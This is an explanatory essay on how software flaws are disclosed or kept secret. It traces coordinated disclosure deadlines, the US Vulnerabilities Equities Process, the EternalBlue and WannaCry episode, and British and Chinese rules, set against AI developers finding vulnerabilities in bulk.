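# Deciding whether to disclose or keep the software flaws that AI developers find by the thousand

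## Software flaws, exploits and the choice to fix or keep them

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone do what its makers meant to prevent, such as reading another person's messages or running commands on a stranger's computer. Every large program contains some. Whoever finds one can help get it fixed, usually by telling the maker, or can keep quiet and use it. Spy agencies, police forces and criminals have uses for unfixed flaws. Some governments have formal procedures for weighing each flaw's usefulness against the safety of everyone who runs the software. Since April 2026, private AI developers have found thousands of flaws outside those procedures.

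A patch is a change to the code that removes a flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. The name refers to the zero days they have had to work on it. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Knowing about a flaw does not give anyone an exploit, and writing one has often taken a skilled person weeks.

An equities decision is a choice between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret, made by weighing the interests on each side. Retention means keeping a flaw secret for later use in intelligence, police or military operations. The US government makes its equities decisions through an interagency procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

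### One flaw, from discovery to installed fix

Suppose a small open-source library reads image files. A library is ready-made code that other programs include. Thousands of programs include this one because few programmers want to write their own image-reading code. Its maintainer, the person who looks after it, is an unpaid volunteer.

Before showing a picture, the library sets aside four bytes of memory for each pixel. It calculates the total by multiplying the width given in the file by the height and then by four, and stores the result in a 32-bit number, which cannot exceed 4,294,967,295. If someone makes a file with a stated width of 32,768 pixels and a height of 32,769, the picture needs 4,295,098,368 bytes. That total doesn't fit, so the stored number wraps around past zero to 131,072, which is exactly enough for one row. The library sets aside that much memory but copies in every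 row, so from the second row onward it overwrites whatever the program had stored in the adjacent memory with bytes chosen by whoever made the file.

That flaw is the vulnerability, and an exploit would be a picture whose extra rows overwrite the address of the program's next instructions, so that it runs the attacker's instead. On a modern phone this is rarely enough, because image-reading code tends to run in a walled-off compartment and the attacker needs another flaw to get out of it. Security researchers call such a sequence of flaws an exploit chain.

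The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled reports of flaws since 1988. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the life of a reported flaw into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. In the invented case, a researcher finds the bad multiplication and emails the maintainer a picture that crashes the library. The maintainer, who has a day job, opens the email a week later. On day 12 she reproduces the crash and moves it ahead of her other bugs. On day 30 she publishes a new version with one added line, which rejects any picture too large for the number, and a short notice explaining why.

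At this point almost nobody is safer, because ordinary people use the image library through other products, such as a browser, a phone or a photo kiosk at the chemist's, and each product has its own copy. The browser company ships the new version on day 40 and the phone company on day 95, but the phone's owner puts off installing it until day 120. The kiosk never gets an update. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, calls the wait between the library's fix and its arrival in other companies' products the "upstream patch gap".

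Meanwhile, anyone can read the added line and see which multiplication went wrong. Google Project Zero (2019) usually treats a public source-code patch as equivalent to publishing the flaw, even when nobody has labelled it a security fix, because attackers study patches to work out what was fixed. They also do this with compiled programs whose source code isn't available. So people who haven't installed a patch can be in more danger after its release than before.

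Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of the team's reports, shows that in 2026 the volunteers behind FreeType, a library for drawing fonts, fixed four flaws in zero to four days each. Samsung took 75 to 77 days to fix each of four flaws in its image-reading code. For 46 of the 57 fixed flaws on the 2026 list in early November, Project Zero did not know when the fix first reached a user's device.

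### What a finder can do with it

The researcher in the example told the maintainer. She had other options, and each leaves different people better off.

- She can tell the maker. Users gain once they install the fix, and she may get credit or money. Until then they depend on the maker's diligence, and on nobody else having found the same mistake.
- A coordinator, a third party that passes reports between finders and makers, helps when many companies ship the same code or when the maker does not answer. In October 2001 a Finnish university group found a flaw so widespread that it decided not to publish, and CERT took over the contact with makers; according to Crypto-Gram, the number of companies involved explains much of the long delay that followed. More people also learn the secret. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows early notice to trusted parties who can help, among them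 its sponsors and operators of critical infrastructure. Menke (2000), in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*, described the center as funded by the Defense Department, so telling a coordinator may also mean telling part of a government.
- She can tell a government directly, which then makes the equities decision for her. Users gain if officials pass the report on and stay exposed if they retain it. There can be a legal reason to go this way: HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* lists a French law of 2016 that protects finders who act in good faith and report only to the state's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI.
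- If she publishes everything at once, defenders and attackers learn of the flaw on the same day. A skilled administrator can switch off the image reader that afternoon, while most people can do nothing until a patch comes. She can also publish a warning and hold back the technical details, an option that CERT/CC calls limited disclosure.
- She can sell it, and then the buyer decides. Some buyers report what they buy to the maker. Others resell exploits to police forces or intelligence agencies, and she is paid for a secret whose value lasts only while users remain exposed.
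- She can use it herself, usually a crime. The targets lose, and so may she, since a victim who catches the attack can recover the exploit and have the flaw fixed.
- She can do nothing. No one gains, and users remain open to rediscovery, which is a second party independently finding a flaw that someone already knows. How often silence ends badly is hard to establish: CERT/CC notes that data on non-disclosure are scarce because the flaws are hidden by definition.

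### The quarrel over publishing, and the deadline that settled most of it

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw told the maker quietly and waited. Schneier (2001) describes the problems with this practice in his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. CERT became a clearinghouse, which today means a body that collects reports of flaws, removes duplicates, ranks them and coordinates fixes. It would not publish a flaw until a fix existed, so makers had no reason to hurry, and flaws stayed unfixed for years. Some companies threatened researchers who wanted to talk about them. Frustrated researchers began posting complete details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, a practice known as full disclosure.

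In October 2000, CERT/CC announced a new policy of publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (Hernan, 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). It made exceptions for cases such as active attacks or fixes that required changing a technical standard. The disclosure window is the number of days between reporting a flaw and publishing it.

A year later, Microsoft's head of security response argued against full disclosure itself in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001). A run of worms, programs that spread from computer to computer without help, had just caused damage that he put in the billions of dollars. Culp pointed out that every one of them used a flaw after someone had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting it, and that some used the same code and file names as those instructions. He also argued that administrators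 do not need to know how a flaw works to install the patch. Patches had been available before the worms spread, some for as much as a year, but few people had applied them.

Schneier answered that Culp assumed the researcher who publishes a flaw is the first to find it, when attackers had sometimes known about it for months or years. He argued that without the threat of publication, software makers would go back to denying that flaws existed. He described the danger from a flaw as a curve over time. The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when someone writes an easy-to-use exploit, and falls after a patch but never reaches zero. He called the area under the curve the "window of exposure", and both sides wanted to keep it small.

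Schneier and Culp were closer than their rhetoric suggested. Schneier favored giving the maker a few weeks' notice, thought it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use exploits, and opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in something like air traffic control. They disagreed about whether makers would fix flaws without the threat of publication. The worms Culp cited are good evidence that published exploits help attackers, but little evidence of how fast Microsoft would have written the patches if nobody had been able to publish.

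Google later supplied some evidence on that point that supports Schneier. Its researchers had let software makers set the timetable for more than a decade, and Google Project Zero says many fixes took over six months and some never came. Google is using its own experience to justify its policy, but it had tried both methods on real companies, which few others had done.

Microsoft dropped the loaded phrase "responsible disclosure" in 2010. Its *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) asked finders to report flaws privately to the maker or a coordinator and give the maker a chance to offer a tested fix before details came out, but it set no deadline. Coordinated disclosure has since become the general name for telling the maker privately, allowing time for a fix, then publishing.

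In *Announcing Project Zero*, Evans (2014) promised that Google's team would report flaws only to the maker and work toward a fix "in a reasonable time". In practice the team gave makers 90 days, and Google (2015) extended that deadline to all its researchers. The company called 90 days a middle-of-the-road choice between CERT's 45 days and the 120 days given by the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws and reports them to makers. Google also added a 14-day grace period for makers that had already scheduled a patch.

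Most makers met the deadline. By July 2025, the team had reported 2,131 flaws under it and published only 95 without a patch. One company's response time improved by 40 percent over seven years. The team was elite, had Google's name behind it and reported mostly to companies with paid security staff, so these results may not apply to volunteers who maintain software in their spare time.

The obvious objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it endangers users. Project Zero replies that its reports usually describe only one link of an exploit chain, and that anyone able to build the rest could have found another way in. This is plausible, but it depends on exploits taking a lot of work to write and on the unfixed flaws being few (95 in eleven years, or about nine a year).

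By 2024 the standard form of disclosure was Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*. A software maker has 90 days to release a patch. If it does, Project Zero publishes the details of the flaw 30 days after the patch's release, so that users have time to install it. If the maker misses the deadline and has no patch coming within a grace period, Project Zero publishes the details on day 90. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker has seven days instead of 90.

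### Numbers, scores and rewards

People who report and fix flaws need to know that they are talking about the same one. Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system has given publicly known flaws shared labels, each with a year and a serial number. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the system with government money. Different kinds of organizations can assign the numbers, including coordinators and large software makers. A maker that numbers flaws in its own products can decline to number an embarrassing one. The original format had room for only 9,999 flaws a year, so the organizers had to lengthen it in 2015.

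Severity scores help people decide what to patch first. The usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, runs from 0 to 10. The score depends on whether an attacker can attack over a network, whether they need a password or a victim's click, and how much they could read, alter or break. Under version 3.1, the invented image flaw would score 8.8, or "high", if opening a picture from the internet gave an attacker full control of the program. The base score's main weakness is that it is the same for a ministry's mail server and an offline photo kiosk. In CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, Andrew Costis of the security firm AttackIQ warns against ranking flaws on severity alone, without asking whether they give attackers a path to critical systems.

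Bug bounties are payments from software makers to people who report flaws. They give finders some reason not to sell the flaws elsewhere. The largest companies were slow to offer bounties. MCPmag's *Security Watch* (2010) reported that Microsoft would welcome reports but not pay for them, and Microsoft began paying three years later.

### What the custom takes for granted

The 90-day custom assumes that people fix flaws at human speed. One person reads the report, another writes the patch, others test it, and the deadline keeps them moving. CERT/CC defends its 45-day policy on the same grounds, saying that 45 days is already tough for a large organization. Reports were also few enough for people to handle. Project Zero's total averages fewer than 200 a year, spread over many makers.

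The 90-day custom also assumes that a reported flaw stays private for months, which even its defenders never fully believed. Project Zero set a deadline partly because attackers find many of the same flaws, though it admits it cannot tell which ones. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more people know a secret and as they keep it longer. Supporters of the 90-day period hoped that most flaws would stay private long enough. In 2026, some finders announced shorter periods.

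CERT/CC reduces disclosure to deciding what to do with knowledge of a flaw, and who else needs to know and when. A researcher with one flaw can settle that in an afternoon. A company with thousands makes an equities decision each time it chooses which flaws to report, to whom, in what order and when to publish. A flaw it puts off reporting stays as open as one a spy agency has chosen to keep. Can government review or the researchers' 90-day disclosure custom handle this many decisions? If a government wants one of the flaws left open, who should decide?

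## 2008 to 2024: how the US government decides on one flaw at a time

The US government has used software flaws for spying since at least the 1990s. For years the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying agency, decided alone which flaws to keep, according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Healey, 2016), a Columbia University study based on interviews with officials. NSA also protects the government's secret networks, so its staff included people who favored disclosing flaws as well as people who favored keeping them. It developed a strong internal review in the early 2000s, but no other department had a formal say in the decisions.

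Keeping a flaw secret carried less risk for Americans during the Cold War. The Soviet Union built its own communications equipment, so a weakness in a Soviet system put no American company at risk. Once foreign governments and Americans used the same routers and operating systems, a flaw that exposed a foreign ministry's computers also exposed those of an American hospital.

In January 2008 President George W. Bush signed a classified directive ordering several departments to write a joint plan for offensive cyber capabilities, and their plan recommended a Vulnerabilities Equities Process. A group led by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies, worked out the details in 2008 and 2009. *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose, That Is the Question* (Polley, 2022), a doctoral dissertation on the process, dates the first official version, which was also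 classified, to February 16, 2010.

The 2010 policy gave other departments seats on an Equities Review Board and a right of appeal. NSA became the secretariat. The policy exempted flaws discovered before 2010 and didn't require anyone to revisit the board's decisions to let agencies keep flaws.

In practice the board hardly functioned. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, says in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that from 2010 to 2013 NSA reviewed the flaws it found and followed the policy internally. But the cases did not reach the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security decisions, he says. NSA was the only agency that took part in the interagency process during those years.

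### Heartbleed brings the process into the open

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked many documents about the agency's surveillance, and Obama appointed a review group. The group recommended that the government generally have zero-days patched, and use one only in rare cases, briefly, and after senior officials from all the relevant departments had approved. Obama accepted this in January 2014 and moved the final decision from the NSA to the White House, with Daniel as chair. The new policy was also classified.

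In April 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the code that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Bloomberg News reported that NSA had known of the flaw for at least two years and had used it to gather intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence said the government had not known of it before the announcement. To support this denial, the office told the public for the first time that the government had a process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, and that the process favored disclosure.

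Two weeks later, in a White House blog post titled *Heartbleed*, Daniel (2014) listed nine things he wanted to know when an agency asked to keep a flaw secret. How much do core internet systems, critical infrastructure and the economy depend on the product? Is the risk significant if nobody patches the flaw, and how much harm could a hostile state or criminal group do with it? Would the government notice if someone else were exploiting it? How badly does the government need the intelligence, and could it get that another way? Could it use the flaw for a short time and then disclose it? How likely is someone else to find the flaw? Can anyone patch it or reduce the danger? Daniel added that there were "no hard and fast rules", and he didn't say how much weight each answer should carry.

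The policy itself was still secret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, sued for its release in 2014 under the Freedom of Information Act. Government lawyers first claimed that the entire document was classified, then released a redacted copy just before a court battle. They had blacked out every reference to offensive use, including two words that the government had already published in an older document. The government released another copy in January 2016, and Polley estimates that about half the text remains redacted.

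### EternalBlue and WannaCry

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published fifteen exploits that almost certainly came from the NSA. Several relied on zero-days in firewalls, the devices that screen a network's traffic, from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. Healey points out that these flaws were natural candidates for disclosure under Daniel's criteria, because the firewalls were security products made by American companies and used in critical infrastructure. But the exploits dated from 2013, before the White House took over disclosure decisions.

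NSA had known for three years that outsiders might have these tools. It tuned its sensors to detect anyone else using them, saw no sign of that, and did not warn Cisco. Healey calls this a possible success, since the agency went on using the flaws and apparently nobody else did. That judgment holds only up to the day the exploits were published, when anyone could download them and no patch existed.

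The group's most damaging release, in April 2017, included EternalBlue, an exploit for the part of Windows that shares files over a network. The mistake was much like the one in the invented image library. Windows miscalculated the size of a list, set aside too little memory and wrote past the end of it. An attacker could exploit this by sending the right messages to a machine that accepted them, without the user opening anything, so a program could spread from computer to computer unaided.

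NSA had used the flaw for more than five years, former officials told The Washington Post. When the agency learned that it had lost the tool, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14, 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On May 12 a worm called WannaCry began using it to spread, encrypting people's files and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to turn patients away. The US government later blamed North Korea. In June malware called NotPetya used the same exploit and spread from Ukraine to shipping, drug and food companies around the world. The US government attributed that attack to the Russian military.

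If NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, far fewer machines would have been vulnerable in 2017. Defenders of retention can fairly point out that the patch was 59 days old when WannaCry struck, so every victim with a supported version of Windows could have installed it. But disclosure would have given Microsoft only a description of the flaw, while the Shadow Brokers released a working, reliable exploit that NSA engineers had built. Other attackers might have built one by studying the patch, though probably not all of them, and not immediately.

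EternalBlue is a poor test of the interagency board. If the former officials' dates are right, NSA began keeping the flaw by early 2012, when the process was dormant, and there is no public evidence that other departments ever voted on it. The case is a strong argument against letting the agency that uses a flaw decide whether to keep it, and for reviewing such decisions later. It also shows a gap in Daniel's nine questions, which cover the chance that somebody else finds a flaw but not the chance that somebody steals it.

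### One flaw's path through the 2017 charter

On November 15, 2017, the White House published a new charter for the process. The Washington Times (2017) linked the release to growing concern that the government was hoarding exploits, after it lost classified tools that attackers then used around the world.

If an NSA analyst, rather than an independent researcher, had learned of the image-library flaw, it would have qualified for review because it was newly discovered and not publicly known. The charter counts a flaw as newly discovered if it was discovered after February 16, 2010. Apart from the exceptions described below, a flaw can qualify whether an agency finds it, learns of it from a contractor or buys it. A flaw that a private company finds and keeps from the government does not enter the review.

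The agency submits a description of the flaw, the products affected and a recommendation either to "disseminate" the information or to "restrict" it, the charter's words for disclosure and retention. The submission goes to the secretariat, which is NSA. In this case, NSA is also the submitting agency. The steps after submission follow a timetable.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The secretariat notifies the participating agencies | 1 business day |
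| Agencies with an interest in the flaw agree or object | 5 business days |
| Objectors, the submitting agency and the secretariat seek consensus | 7 business days |
| The Equities Review Board takes up whatever they could not settle | Monthly meeting, or sooner if urgent |
| After a decision to disclose, the submitting agency tells the maker | 7 business days if possible |
| The board reconsiders a flaw it has let an agency keep | Every year |
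| Members decide again after learning that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting a retained flaw | 1 business day |

The NSA might recommend keeping the image flaw because diplomats in a country of interest carry phones that use the library. The Department of Homeland Security would object that Americans carry the same phones. If the two agencies can't agree, the case goes to the board, whose members try to reach consensus and vote if they fail. The preliminary result becomes final unless an agency with a stake in the flaw contests it, which sends the dispute up through the NSC.

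If every step takes the maximum time allowed, the agencies spend 13 business days before the case reaches the board, wait up to a month for a meeting, and then take seven more business days. The library's maintainer would get her email about two months after the analyst found the flaw. Google's Project Zero would have written to her at the start, and about two-thirds of its 90-day disclosure window would have passed by the time that email arrived. Uncontested cases move much faster, and the board can meet early in an emergency.

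The board can also choose something between disclosing a flaw and keeping it. Zero Day lists the options of telling only selected organizations, limiting how agencies may use the flaw, and informing the maker by "indirect means", a phrase the government has not explained. After a disclosure, the submitting agency is supposed to follow up with the maker. If the maker does nothing, or acts too slowly given the danger, the agency reports this to the secretariat and the government can take other protective steps.

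Ten bodies sit on the board: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, belong to the Defense Department's delegation, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) belongs to the Justice Department's. The board is less balanced between offense and defense than it looks, because eight of the ten members are intelligence agencies or contain one. The exceptions are Commerce and the Office of Management and Budget.

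### What the board weighs

An annex to the charter lists four groups of considerations. The defensive group, the longest, covers how widely people use the product and for what, how much access an attacker needs, how likely adversaries are to discover the flaw, and how much harm they could do. It also covers what happens after disclosure: whether the maker would produce a patch, whether users would install it, and whether attackers could study the patch to attack users who hadn't installed it.

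When members weigh intelligence, law enforcement and operational needs, they consider what an agency could learn or do with the flaw, whether the flaw has already proved useful, whether other means would be enough, and whether disclosure would expose secret sources or methods.

The commercial and international groups contain one question each. Members consider how the government's relations with industry, or with other countries, would suffer if it came out that the government had known about the flaw. The commercial question is narrower than its name suggests, because it covers embarrassment to the government but not what a company would lose if someone attacked its customers. People familiar with the process told Polley in interviews that government interests are represented more fully than those of consumers and companies, and Polley recommended expanding the annex.

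The charter's default is to disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, police or national security purposes. Polley notes that the phrase is undefined. The board also has to estimate how dangerous a flaw is with little information. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggled to do this. The company might know how many of its direct customers ran a piece of code, but not how many resellers had built it into medical devices or cash machines. Nobody has a full list of the products that contain code like the image library.

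### Flaws that never reach the board

Some exclusions are minor. A device that is badly configured or was designed without any security does not count as having a vulnerability. Government researchers can skip the review for flaws they already intend to disclose quickly.

The most important exclusion covers agreements with private companies or foreign governments. An agency may buy a flaw under a non-disclosure agreement, or receive it from another country's spies under a memorandum of understanding. If the agreement rules out disclosure, the flaw is exempt from the review. The agency still has to report the exclusion to the board's chair, and the members learn how many flaws each agency has excluded, but the public does not.

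The exclusion has a well-known precedent. In 2016 the FBI wanted to unlock a county-owned iPhone that one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, had used for work. It paid a reported six-figure sum to use a tool, without buying the flaw behind it or learning how it worked, and signed a non-disclosure agreement. Officials then concluded that they knew too little about the flaw to make a review worthwhile. Healey saw that any agency could avoid the review by buying exploits on the same terms, however dangerous the flaw, and he wanted the government to close the loophole. The 2017 charter kept an exemption for such agreements.

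Zero Day explains that a seller needs a non-disclosure agreement when it hopes to sell the same zero-day to other customers. So the exemption is most likely to cover flaws that several buyers may already hold. The board has much less to guess about a flaw on general sale than about an ordinary secret, for which it must estimate the chance of rediscovery, and researchers disagree about how high that chance is.

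### What the published numbers leave out

NSA published the first official figure on disclosure in *Discovering IT Problems, Developing Solutions, Sharing Expertise* (2015). It said it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. The rest, less than 9 percent, were flaws that makers had fixed before NSA told them and flaws that NSA kept for national security reasons.

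The percentage doesn't show how many flaws were involved. Schneier, a security writer, noted in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, on his blog Schneier on Security, that the missing 9 percent could be 1 flaw, 10 or 1,000. The figure also doesn't show when NSA disclosed. EFF noted that the agency could have exploited a flaw first and reported it afterward. Some of EFF's criticism rested on a misreading, or on different wording. It quoted NSA as counting only products "made and used" in the country, and worried that this would exclude open-source software with foreign contributors. With "or" instead of "and", most such software would be included. The figure does exclude flaws in products that Americans neither make nor use, and a senior NSA official later said that the count of retained flaws also left out trivial ones and those in obsolete software.

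Jason Healey concluded from his research that NSA was holding dozens of flaws, but outsiders tended to imagine a larger stockpile. Fortune (2016) reported that when he presented the research at Defcon, a hacker conference, he asked the audience to guess the number. Most people raised their hands for hundreds and some for thousands, but nobody did for dozens.

To reach this estimate, Healey and his students first put the number of flaws kept before 2014 at dozens a year. They based this partly on NSA's 91 percent figure and partly on a leaked budget line of $25.1 million for buying flaws, which they calculated would buy 50 to 250 a year. The top of that range is well above "dozens". For the years after the White House took over, they estimated single digits. Their best evidence was leaked information that the government had kept about two of the roughly 100 flaws it reviewed in one year, probably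 2015. They also noted that security companies had caught attackers using only 40 to 54 zero-days in 2015, which they thought was too few if several governments were each hoarding hundreds. This last argument is weak because a spy agency can use a flaw sparingly to avoid being caught.

Estimating the stock of flaws from yearly numbers requires knowing how long a flaw stays useful. Healey assumed that an unused zero-day has a half-life of about a year, and that agencies lose more by using them. If agencies add nine flaws a year and lose half the stock every year, the stock levels off at 18, when the nine lost each year equal the nine added. Zero Day cites a 2017 study by RAND, a policy research organization, in which flaws from one private seller generally lasted seven years or more. If agencies added nine flaws a year and each lasted seven years, the stock would be 63, and much of what NSA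 kept before 2014 would still be usable. Healey had warned that a release of many more zero-days might push his estimate up. In April 2017, five months after he published, the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue and several other Windows exploits.

The only official count is for fiscal year 2023, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Through the process, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to makers or the public, 29 of them on first submission. The board had reconsidered the other ten from earlier years, so the yearly review does sometimes change the outcome. Agencies had therefore held at least those ten flaws while everyone who used the software was exposed to them. The government hasn't published how long they were held.

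The appendix gives no figure for flaws reviewed, retained or excluded. The old 91 percent can't be applied to the 39 to estimate how many the government kept, because that percentage described NSA's own past reviews and a quarter of the 39 were old cases. The law also required a count of the disclosed flaws that makers went on to patch. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence answered that this was unknown, because the intelligence community does not collect it. Yet the charter has agencies follow up with makers so that the board can judge the response, so either the follow-up isn't happening or nobody is adding up the results.

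Still, the figures show roughly how many flaws the government handles. It reviewed about 100 in the one year for which a number leaked, and in 2023 it disclosed one about every nine days. The timetable, with its rounds of consultation and monthly meeting of senior officials, suits that pace.

### The critics and the officials

Officials have consistently denied hoarding flaws. Daniel said in 2014 that a huge stockpile of undisclosed flaws would not be in the national interest, and later called the idea of a "Raiders of the Lost Ark style" stockpile inaccurate. His successor, Rob Joyce, who had previously run NSA's hacking unit, made the fullest public defense in the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*. He argued that disclosing every flaw would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament" because criminals and hostile states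 would keep looking for flaws and using them. He doubted that American disclosures would fix the specific flaws those adversaries had found. He also said that many countries kept every flaw they discovered and that he knew of none that disclosed them all.

Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, both former intelligence officers, called the process pointless because there was no clear evidence that Russian and Chinese zero-days overlapped with American ones. If they are right, the United States loses a source of intelligence when it discloses a flaw, without depriving its rivals of one. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, disagreed in an interview with Healey. He described the process as one of "checks and balances" on his old agency, and added that "we are not the smartest guys on the planet". Low overlap is the best argument for retention, but it assumes that the government can keep the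 flaws it retains secret. North Korea used EternalBlue after the exploit leaked from the NSA, so it did not have to find the flaw independently.

Secrecy is the most common complaint, and the officials' record on it is poor. Joyce promised annual reports with figures that would disprove the talk of "massive stockpiles". More than three years later, when Polley did her interviews, no unclassified report had come out. Congress had meanwhile required reporting in a defense law of December 2019, and a later amendment called for public figures going back to 2018. The first public report was the page for 2023, which Senator Ron Wyden's office published in early 2025. An aide to Wyden told Zero Day that the public still cannot tell how many decisions are unanimous, or how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones.

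Critics also worry that NSA uses flaws for spying while having a voice on the board and running the secretariat. Under the charter, a flaw that anyone in government finds in equipment or cryptography certified by NSA goes to NSA, which then decides how to present the case. Two former NSC officials, Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, proposed in 2016 that Homeland Security take over as secretariat, but one theme of Polley's interviews was that NSA should keep the job. Moving the office would probably change few outcomes, because the secretariat keeps the records and the calendar while the board makes the decision. The more serious concern, also a theme of Polley's interviews, is that the intelligence agencies' majority on the board may be swaying its decisions.

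The process is not set in law, and that underlies these complaints. Five days after WannaCry began, senators and representatives from both parties introduced the Protecting Our Ability to Counter Hacking Act, or PATCH Act. It would have written the review board into law, made the Secretary of Homeland Security its chair and required reports to Congress, but it never came to a vote. The charter that the White House published six months later met part of the demand for openness, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thanked Joyce for it. But no executive order backs the charter, and Polley concluded that nobody can compel an agency to comply. The charter had put the holder of Joyce's post in charge of the process, but the White House abolished that post in 2018.

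The duty to report is the only part of the process set in law. A president can change the rest and has to tell only the congressional intelligence committees. In early 2025, with the new Trump administration promising more offensive hacking, Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the default being reversed, so that agencies would keep a flaw unless someone gave a reason to disclose it. There is no public sign that the White House amended the charter in 2025 or 2026, but it could have done so without announcing it. In September 2026, Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, proposed their own changes to the process, which Daniel had once chaired, because they expected AI to reveal a large number of flaws soon.

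## 2018 to 2026: rules in Britain, China and the European Union

Like the US charter, Britain's procedure covers only flaws that a government agency already knows about. China instead ordered companies to tell the state about any flaw they learn of in their products. The European Union did the same, but only for flaws that attackers are already using.

### Britain: a review inside the spy agency

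GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, first published its Equities Process in November 2018 and acknowledged that it keeps some of the flaws it finds. Ian Levy, then technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's defensive arm, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* that the default was to disclose. He said exceptions could be made if there was an overriding intelligence case, or if disclosure could make the product's users less safe, which might happen if they had no practical way to install a patch.

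British officials may keep a flaw secret if there is a "clear and overriding" national security benefit, according to *The Equities Process*, a page from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which inspects Britain's spy agencies. The wording is close to the American version and just as open to interpretation.

IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* describes who takes part. Specialists from across the intelligence agencies sit on the Equities Technical Panel. A year earlier, IPCO had listed the NCSC and the Ministry of Defence among the panel's members. The Equity Board brings in other departments as required. A senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, chairs the board and answers to the NCSC's chief executive. The chief executive also chairs the Equities Oversight Committee, which checks that the process is working. The defensive side therefore has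 more formal control than in Washington, where NSA runs the secretariat, but the NCSC is still part of the agency that wants to use the flaws.

SecurityWeek objects that only government bodies decide which flaws to disclose, and that GCHQ has no duty to report to the public. It also points out that Britain and the United States each exempt flaws that the other has shared with them. If the NSA had given GCHQ the flaw behind EternalBlue, the British board would not have weighed the danger to the hospitals that WannaCry later hit. The only review would have been the American one, which was dormant when the NSA began keeping that flaw.

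Britain has an outside inspector, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). GCHQ invited IPCO to oversee its process for deciding whether to disclose or keep flaws in November 2018, and regulations gave the arrangement a legal basis on December 8, 2022. In 2019 the inspectors visited GCHQ twice for briefings and watched a board meeting. IPCO found that officials took care over single decisions but questioned how GCHQ assessed the combined risk of the flaws it kept. This is a serious criticism of any process that reviews flaws one at a time, because each decision to keep a flaw can be reasonable while the total leaves the country badly exposed, and a board looking at one case has little reason to notice.

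### China: two days to tell the ministry

China's Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products took effect on September 1, 2021. Three bodies issued them: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the Cyberspace Administration, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police (Duan and Xie, 2021).

A maker has two days to share a flaw report with MIIT, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. The report must give the product's name, model and version. It must also describe the flaw's technical characteristics and the harm it could do, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, treats the rule as current and also applies it to network operators that discover a flaw. Few makers can write and test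 a patch in two days, so MIIT will usually learn of a flaw while it is still open.

Independent researchers have no such deadline. The rules only encourage them to report flaws to the maker, according to HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. But they may not exaggerate a flaw's danger or release code that demonstrates an exploit, as Dark Reading's *China's Claim on Vulnerability Details Could Chill Researchers* explains. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports that they may not publish before a patch exists unless they have arranged it with the maker and MIIT. They also may not give details to any foreign organization except the maker, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026).

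The encouragement may be a requirement in practice. Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not reported a flaw in Log4j, an open-source library that other people maintain. Cary and Del Rosso infer that companies must also tell MIIT about flaws they find in someone else's code.

### Where the Chinese reports go

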